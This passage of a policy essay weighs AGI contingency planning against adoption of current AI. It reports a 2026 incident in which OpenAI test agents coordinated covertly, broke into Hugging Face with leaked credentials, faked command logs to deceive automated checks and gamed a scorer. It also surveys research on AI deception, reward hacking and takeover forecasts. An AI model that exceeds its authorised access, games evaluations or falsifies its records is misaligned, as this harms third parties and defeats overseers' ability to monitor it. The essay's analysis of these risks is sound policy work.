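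Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to teach public employees of all kinds to use AI, and to warn them about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. They also want the government to modernise its computers and data, which would probably take billions of dollars in procurement over a few years, especially at the Pentagon. A bureaucracy that used AI well could also encourage private firms, where 88 per cent of pilot projects never reach production, according to industry surveys they cite. They want more public computing power for university researchers, including those who work on AI safety.

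These proposals are an alternative to racing for AGI, and almost none of them is an argument against planning for an emergency. Horowitz and Kahn write that none of their steps means officials should "abandon thinking about AGI". They object to pursuing AGI at the expense of adoption. Rehearsing a response to an escaped model would interfere with adoption only if it took people or money away from that work.

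### Eric Schmidt and the chip controls

Eric Schmidt and the technology analyst Selina Xu had made a similar case in the *New York Times* in August 2025. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes their main argument in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. Schmidt and Xu wrote that science had not found a clear path to superhuman intelligence. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on that goal was alienating the public and "bypassing crucial opportunities" to use existing technology, while China put it to use.

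Schmidt's other statements complicate his support for this charge. Farrell points out that a few months earlier Schmidt had written in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. In March, as Fortune (2025) reported, he and two co-authors had proposed a strategy of deterrence and international cooperation for superintelligence, while opposing a Manhattan Project. In December he wrote in *Time*, in *How the U.S. Can Lead* (2025), that AGI could shift the global balance of power. It is consistent to believe both that AGI would matter enormously and that companies are neglecting the tools they have. But Schmidt's confidence about the date changed a great deal in a few months, which is a good reason not to base policy on anyone's predicted date.

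Farrell focuses more on what Washington had already done. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, accepting lost exports and worse relations as a result. Several former officials told the researcher Graham Webster that key people believed AI was approaching a point at which it could give one country major advantages, and some thought that self-improving systems might be close. Farrell argues that if that belief was wrong, much of the reason for the policy disappears.

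The controls had other justifications, since advanced chips also help armies use ordinary military AI. Still, they are the best evidence that belief in AGI has pushed aside other American interests. But that evidence concerns acting on a forecast, and making an emergency plan would not have reduced chipmakers' sales.

### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided", as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains more fully why they expect AI to spread slowly. It separates inventing a method from developing products, and both of these from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to find out whether the model is safe for its patients,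 train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. When factories first replaced steam power with electricity, many gained little until their owners redesigned the building and the work around the new motors, which took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the right policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and recover when AI causes harm, without having to predict the specific harm. They recommend accident-reporting rules, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for software defenders in adopting AI. They are wary of nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

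Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect the benefits of AI to arrive gradually, but a weaker reason to expect the same of accidents and attacks. A criminal with an AI product can steal patient records from a hospital that has never bought one. The escaped model in the earlier example needed two rented computers, and no factory had to be reorganised first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the harm depends on what the model can reach, and that defenders will have AI too. They would be right, but only if someone has prepared the defences in advance. Several of their own recommendations would fit easily into a plan by Chorev and Predd.

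### What the results of 2026 have overtaken

Horowitz and Kahn's claim that models reason shallowly and generalise poorly has held up least well. Later scores on the ARC puzzles count against it, and models can now carry out long tasks on computers, sometimes including tasks nobody gave them. Government policy has changed too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give agencies access to some models for up to 30 days before a wider release, as Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes. The order covers highly advanced models that pass a classified threshold of cybersecurity ability, which would have little purpose if models were only slightly better than those of 2022.

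GPT-5 may well have been a normal advance, but it was a poor guide to progress over the following year. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Executives have their own reasons for calling for a slowdown, but it would be odd to do so if progress had stalled.

The complaints about memory and continual learning are harder to judge. Developers have given models ways to keep notes and search their earlier work, which partly compensates for these gaps, but this is different from learning on the job as a new employee does. Models still make things up. Researchers still cannot agree on what AGI is, so Horowitz and Kahn's point about the missing finish line is as strong as it was in 2025.

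Their premise about diffusion has held up much better, because it concerns organisations. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, from June 2026, estimates that the best open Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones, and argues that the gap hardly matters to an army that needs years to adopt either. Someone who dismissed AGI in 2025 mainly because the models reasoned badly should now take it more seriously. But better models also strengthen the case for adoption, since an office that cannot use them misses out on more.

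### Where the Pentagon's money and staff go

Planning for AGI does not appear to be crowding out the use of existing AI, judging by the Pentagon's spending. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems, had $225 million in fiscal 2026. The administration asked for $55 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much. Senator Joni Ernst gave both figures at a hearing in May, according to The Cipher Brief.

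Congress is unlikely to provide all of that. The administration put $53.6 billion for expanding drone production, apparently nearly all of the increase, into a separate $350 billion bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The Senate committee added $3 billion for DAWG to the ordinary defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, which also describes the request. House appropriators allotted DAWG $1 billion and called the separate bill "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senator Mitch McConnell thought it "safe to conclude" that no such bill would pass, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill*. Defense Daily reported that Democrats then won both chambers in November, which probably makes the bill's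 prospects worse. But even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG had the year before.

There seems to be no public figure for what the United States spends on AGI contingencies. MeriTalk's accounts of the two defence bills don't give one. Some spending is also hard to classify, such as the $46 billion the administration has requested for government-owned AI infrastructure, which could run today's models, train much more capable ones or do both. The hypothetical planning office from the earlier calculation, at $10 million a year, would cost one 5,500th of the DAWG request, so even if all of that money were wasted, it would barely affect drone purchases.

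The use of chatbots has grown quickly too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that "maybe 80,000" people in the department had used AI before it introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. He claimed that up to 2 million a week were now using it, MeriTalk reported. Stanley was promoting the platform, however, and the Pentagon had ordered its staff to use it, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force*. His figure also includes people who ask for only one summary a week, so it doesn't show how many offices have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such changes happen slowly. Still, the numbers don't support the claim that AGI planning has distracted the Pentagon from rolling out the tools it has.

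The safe use of those tools has received much less attention. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report in October 2026 on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. The office in charge of this work had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI strategy. A council meant to help parts of the department share lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

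The auditors also asked officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. But these are the nearer needs that critics have in mind, and they include the kind of overreliance on machines that Lindsay worries about.

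Officials did not cite AGI when they explained the neglect to the auditors. They said the responsible AI staff had been too busy writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide resources on AI risk to organise council meetings. They also said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Work on current AI had therefore crowded out some of its oversight. The obstacles to adoption look similarly ordinary. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that an earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's internal policies prevented it from collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

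AGI planning probably doesn't crowd out nearer needs by taking their funding. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that most investment in AI in the United States is private. If officials in Washington stopped discussing AGI, companies would still spend their investors' money on building it, and none of that money would go to nearer needs such as training clerks in the Department of Veterans Affairs.

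Expert staff and the attention of senior officials are much scarcer. If one of the three people in the responsible AI office spent a year on AGI exercises, the office would lose a third of its staff for that year. Emil Michael, whose organisation now includes that office, is designing the new system for reporting AI incidents. He also answered Ernst's questions about autonomous weapons and agreed that the department's rules on them "absolutely" needed updating. Time he spends on a hypothetical superintelligence would leave him less for those rules, and this loss would not appear in any budget.

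The AI Now Institute is more concerned about politics than staffing. It argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse not to act on the AI already in use. A minister can appear serious about AI by discussing a future catastrophe, without confronting companies that sell faulty products today. This is plausible, though attention to advanced models can also help with present problems. The order that set up the voluntary reviews directed officials to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to defensive AI tools.

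### Measures that serve both aims

Many of the steps that AGI planners want are no-regret measures that would also help with today's AI. Cyber defence is the clearest case. According to Mondaq's August 2026 report, the administration launched GOLD EAGLE in July 2026, a clearing house that uses advanced AI models to find software flaws and tells operators of important systems which to fix first. A hospital that repairs a flaw protects itself from criminals now and would also prevent an escaped model from using that flaw later.

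Incident reporting also serves both current needs and AGI planning. If a targeting system misidentifies a truck in an exercise, other units with similar software should hear about it quickly. The same contacts would be useful if a model copied itself abroad. Six of the ten parts of the Pentagon the auditors surveyed said sharing resources and good practice would help them use AI responsibly, so there is already some demand for such a system.

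Technical staff may be the most valuable investment. An engineer who can test whether a drone's software will recognise a school bus could probably also tell the White House whether a company's account of an escaped model made sense. Filling the seven empty posts would cost very little compared with either version of the DAWG budget, and it would reduce the competition for experts that makes crowding out a real danger.

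AGI planners often also want wider adoption of AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, describe five contests with China, only one of which is the race to AGI. They think America's position is more precarious in the other four, which include using AI in the economy and in the security agencies.

Other measures help with nearer needs or with an AGI emergency, but not both. A course on writing instructions for a chatbot will help an office with its paperwork but do almost nothing if people lose control of an AI. More drones will not help officials find a model on a foreign server. A procedure for shutting down much of the internet, or research into hardware that could contain a superintelligent system, would have little use if AI stayed roughly as capable as it is now. Planners have to justify these last two measures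 by the chance and severity of the emergency, because no hospital or supply depot will benefit in the meantime.

Some measures, such as wider access for AI agents or the release of a model's weights, help one aim and harm the other. Releasing the weights lets universities and small firms use and study the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count towards resilience, but nobody can recall the copies if the model later proves dangerous. An official deciding whether to allow the release still has to choose between the two aims, even if the two sides agree on everything else.

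## What the evidence says about loss of control

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents in what it thought was a sealed environment, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside it.

The incident is the most detailed evidence available on how AI systems get around their limits, because it happened on real computers and left a long written record. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

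### A test with the safeguards off

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous it is and which safeguards it needs. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

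About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend to release this model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with more safeguards.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents also had enough computing time to keep trying for days.

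OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other there. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company replaced the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that a message board existed or why it mattered.

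### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the new store. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found the message and sent over a thousand of their own. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and eventually signed some messages to stop other agents from impersonating them.

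The agents worked out the correct flags within hours, without using the flaws they were supposed to exploit. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had not installed it, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

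This search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents found ways into the company's servers, and over 90 per cent of those then established on the board joined in. They ran their own commands on 41 data-processing servers, gained administrator access to part of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, and the outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

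When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it got in touch the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems and set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they realised that the two companies were probably looking into the same incident.

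### What the agents were after

Investigators know about the agents' motives mainly from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" are shorthand for what this text contained and how the agents behaved, and do not imply that the agents had feelings.

The two accounts of the attack agree that the agents broke into a company to pass a test, but differ on what they were looking for. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their task had no proper solution. Of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, about 60 focused mainly on the scorer and about 30 on solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check this classification closely,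 and the two motives often overlapped.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent refused to take part. Another considered emailing a researcher from a hijacked account and first asked the board for permission. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the email was apparently never sent. But such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to.

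Agents also faked part of the record of their own commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases investigators found were small trials. The agents were mainly trying to deceive automated checks, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. In one exception, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics.

Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help others on the board. This differs from the usual picture of a machine that resists being switched off, but it might be more worrying in one respect, since a group whose members will sacrifice themselves can try riskier things.

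Some of these findings are less certain than the numbers make them seem. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the scope of their inquiry and could remove confidential details. The researchers had to use AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. The basic account of events is much more certain, because Hugging Face investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials.

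### Other agents, other tests

There are other cases besides Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). The institute's figures are useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong, which accounts of famous incidents usually leave out.

The rate for ExploitGym is harder to work out. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, but the others may not all have been following the rules. In a sample of other entries in the same part of the software store, more than 90 per cent seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks.

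Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that its staff had set up incorrectly. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Together with the visa applications and false police tip Anthropic disclosed in October, these cases make it hard to blame the behaviour on one company's training methods.

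### A rehearsal for takeover or a badly run test

In a series of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover, he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's AI testing agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

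80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that republished the lectures, wrote in a summary that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The agents found each other, pooled their abilities, gained access to more and more computers and continued despite knowing it was wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, the two main escalations missing were treating humans as obstacles to overcome and having the ambition to take over completely.

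Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, attributes the same events to bad training and bad security. Undetected cheating had earned rewards in training, so the models learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge amounts of computing power, put them in a poorly secured environment and turned off its standard safeguards. On this account, the models' behavior doesn't require a will of their own. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to extremes to find out how it fails, and points out that every high-profile incident happened in this kind of setting.

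The comparison with test flights works well for ExploitGym, which was meant to be extreme. It works less well for the visa applications, because companies want agents to do routine office work like filling out forms. The applications were still only practice, though, and there is no public evidence that a commercial model with its normal safeguards on has carried out an attack like July's.

The essay also calls misalignment incoherent, since people use the word both for a model that obeys an order to design a bioweapon and for one that disobeys an order not to hack. The word is loose, but nobody needs it to describe what happened in July, because the instructions told each agent which flaw to use and none of them mentioned Hugging Face.

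Christiano also thinks that training taught the models to cheat, because it rewards high scores however the models get them. OpenAI's own review supports this. In one training task, an agent found a way to copy a hidden answer and was rewarded for it, and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common as training went on. The two sides disagree over whether developers can reliably train this behaviour out, so showing that the agents learned it does not settle the argument. Christiano warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. He also gives no single current method better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, according to Patel's (2026) summary of his November interview in *Paul Christiano*.

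OpenAI has tested a small part of this. When it repeated the exercise with the instructions and setup it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some tests. This is good evidence for the Breakthrough view that normal safeguards matter a lot. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a product with millions of users. If one long task in 10,000 still ended in a break-in, a million such tasks would produce 100 break-ins.

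The best evidence for choosing between the two readings would be how a model behaves when a person tries to stop it and it would score higher by carrying on. The July record contains only a hint of this. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access, some of the remaining ones took the problem for a technical fault and decided to wait, and one told the board that the route no longer worked. They did not target the people who had locked them out, but they also showed little sign of understanding that people had done it on purpose.

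A proper experiment would take a persistent model that its developer had retrained not to cheat, restore the normal safeguards and give it an unfamiliar task. Partway through, a supervisor would order it to stop. If models reliably obeyed, even when they had reason to think nobody would check, the Breakthrough reading would look much stronger. If they lied to the supervisor or tried to disable the controls, that would be the first of the two escalations that were absent in July. Even reliable obedience would leave some doubt, since a model might behave well because it recognised the test.

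This question was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work. METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and The Decoder reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The July model is no longer available for such tests because OpenAI has encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from using it.

### Reviews of the wider research

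Before the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 of these studies in October. They started with eight properties that might help an AI escape control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

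| Property | What it means | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well without doing the task as intended | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Carrying a wrong goal from training into new situations | Weakly plausible |
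| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or modification | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making copies of itself and keeping them running | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Understanding what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. "Weakly" means that the evidence supports the concern but the studies have serious flaws. For example, a model may appear to deceive people because the researchers' instructions led it to play a deceptive character. Only two studies examined replication, and their results pointed in opposite directions.

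The review's lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, so readers might suspect exaggeration. The choice of studies probably did favour striking results, as Uuk and colleagues admit. This makes the modest rating more believable, because studies chosen this way would be more likely to produce a strong rating.

No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. This may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous properties, because a researcher cannot responsibly let an AI copy itself across the internet to see whether it succeeds. Officials who wait for strong evidence of this kind may therefore get it only after an accident, though the difficulty of proving a danger is not evidence that it exists.

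The review covers models up to the middle of 2025, so it leaves out the agents in the July incident. That incident is strong real-world evidence of reward hacking and fair evidence that agents will deceive automated checks. It adds little on replication, because the agents took over servers to gather information and did not set up copies of their own model there. It counts against self-preservation, since many agents put their own runs at risk. The evidence on situational awareness is mixed, because the agents understood that someone would score them but were wrong about how. Companies have also released new models since July, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*.

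More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviewed published research for the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February. The report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. This was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2025, but it has needed qualifying since July, because agents have now defeated the security of two technology companies without human help. The agents did not then escape human control.

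The report series also separates active loss of control, in which AI systems resist or get around oversight, from the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer supervise them. Uuk and colleagues left out the passive kind, and the July attack provides no evidence about it. Evidence for it would have to come from how offices and armies use AI.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

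In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues tested the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. Nuclear war seemed unable to kill everyone, but they could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. An AI would need to have the goal of causing extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people so that nobody stopped it, and keep itself running without human help.

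RAND ruled out nuclear extinction because there are too few usable warheads, but thought that an AI might secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gas to make the planet uninhabitable. The Breakthrough essay questions why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads. A partial answer is that warheads need uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, while ordinary chemical plants can make the gases. But it is hard to believe that nobody would notice factories producing them on the scale required.

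The essay also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. This is right, and it matters for planning because response plans are for disasters that people survive. RAND's study is more useful as a list of things to watch for. The July agents controlled other people's computers and deceived some automated checks, but they showed no wish to harm anyone and depended entirely on machines that people ran for them.

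### Forecasts that do not converge

Forecasts of AGI still vary widely. Brundage forecasts it for the end of 2027, while Lindsay puts the chance at practically nil. Patel reports that, if nobody slows down, Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Christiano bases part of his case on mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way, with AI systems designing their successors. The question is fair, but a computer can often check a proof quickly, while testing a new way to train a model can take weeks and a lot of expensive hardware. Christiano accepts that AI research is "messier"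 and more limited by computing power.

Estimates of the chance of disaster are just as scattered:

- Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).
- Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years in September 2026, according to the same article.
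- In November he put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
- He also said that the odds of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Christiano's numbers are hard to reconcile. A 10 per cent chance in the first year and 15 per cent over three years would leave only about 5 points for the second and third years, yet he says that much of the risk lies further out. He may have become more worried between September and November, or been describing different events. He says that any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count.

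A year of dramatic incidents hasn't brought the forecasts closer together, partly because people are still forecasting different things. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation. That question sounds almost identical, but the combined forecast gave even odds only by 2116, 69 years later.

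New evidence can also fail to bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent and another thinks it is 30 per cent. Both decide that the Hugging Face attack is twice as likely in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. The first should now raise their estimate to about 2 per cent and the second to about 46 per cent, which widens the gap from 29 points to 44. In practice they will probably also disagree about how strongly the attack points to a takeover. Someone who already expected any badly trained model to behave like this under those conditions has little reason to change their estimate.

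Whether a forecast of takeover comes true also depends on how people respond to it. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes that companies rush, and he hopes they won't. If they slow down and nothing terrible happens, that could be because the warning worked or because there was never any danger. Forecasts of AGI are easier to check. By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether Brundage was right, at least under his own definition of AGI.

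### Unauthorised action without lasting escape

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents sometimes do things on other people's computers that nobody authorised, and that they may carry on after recognising that they should not. Governments can now justify planning for this with real cases instead of thought experiments. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". An engineer at Hugging Face was calmer, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Both could be right, since agents that weren't trying to do harm still got deep into a company's systems.

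Nobody has yet seen an AI escape human control and stay free. In July, the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and OpenAI could end their runs once it understood what was happening. Planning for an AI that survives a determined effort to shut it down is still based mainly on theory and on how the models are improving.

The case for planning to notice and stop an incident quickly is much stronger, because people failed at both. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May, but it did not discover that its own agents were behind the attack until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. By 23 July its staff had reported that every use of that family of research models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running.

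## Which worst case: losing control of AI or losing the race to China

On 23 September 2026, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon rejected calls to slow down AI. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards are in place, MeriTalk reported. Both men could say they were assuming the worst, but Stanley was worried about losing America's lead over China, and Sanders about what companies might build if nobody stopped them.

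An official told to act on the worst case therefore has to decide which one. The crash programme and the moratorium that Mitre discussed with RAND each guard against one disaster but make the other more likely. A crash programme to stay ahead of China may set off a race, which leaves laboratories less time to check that they can control what they build. A moratorium gives them that time, but Mitre warns that a rival could carry on and turn the technology into a weapon.

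Smaller decisions raise the same problem. Suppose an American laboratory finds a much better way to make AI models follow instructions. Washington should share the method with China if the main danger is a rogue AI from anywhere in the world, but keep it secret if the main danger is a Chinese lead, because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful.

The Pentagon can keep one contingency plan for an escaped model and another for a Chinese breakthrough, and use whichever it needs. The two worst cases conflict when a government builds its main policy around one of them. People have proposed at least three such policies.

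### Staying ahead

The Trump administration's main worst case is that China develops AGI first. "The risk of not being first is high," Jay Clayton said when he took over the White House task force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI* (2026). He said coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first "will better enable us to address those risks". Stanley was blunter in September, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

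In a CNBC interview, Jay Clayton rejected a pause but said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Scott Bessent has said that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

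The argument is reasonable if China will build these systems whatever America does. A country that stopped alone would face the same systems a little later, in a rival's hands, with less expertise to defend itself. But the argument also depends on the United States being able to keep its lead, and on that lead making it safer.

Calling a pause "unilateral disarmament" is a good reply to someone who wants America to stop on its own, but a poor one to Sanders, who has called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause together. The comparison with disarmament is also loose, since a country that stops improving its models still has the ones it built.

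A bigger problem is that winning the race does not help a country that cannot control its AI. A rogue American system could attack American hospitals as easily as a Chinese one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from the leading American company, and its lead over Chinese laboratories did not prevent the attack.

A lead over China could make AI safer if the leading companies were willing to use it for safety work. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a new model needs four months of extra safety work. They can do the work and still finish first, but only if they stop making the model more powerful for those four months. If they try to protect every month of their lead, they will never find a convenient time to stop. Advocates of staying ahead rarely say when they would use the lead for such a pause.

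Companies already seem to be doing the opposite. In the volume on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that developers sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days or weeks. More efficient testing may explain some of this change. Brundage doubts it explains all of it, because companies keep releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did.

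The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the same objection about governments in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which each country removes safety rules because it fears a rival without such rules will move faster. If both countries do this, neither gains much on the other and both are more exposed to accidents and misuse. Abiri also doubts that a lead would last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

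The gap in test scores probably understates America's advantage, since a country with more chips can run many more copies of a similar model. A government can also race without abandoning regulation, which is what Clayton says he wants. But his comparison with aviation has a limit. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes, which works for incidents like July's but would be impossible after a permanent loss of control.

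### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a race for superintelligence would fail because other countries would not allow it. They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

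Suppose Beijing learns that an American company is about to let AI systems design their own successors with little human help. If the company loses control of them, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, the United States may become strong enough to dictate terms. Beijing has a reason to stop the project in either case, and data centres are easy to damage. Washington knows this, so it does not let the project begin, and China holds back from similar projects for the same reason.

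Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Saboteurs secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often.
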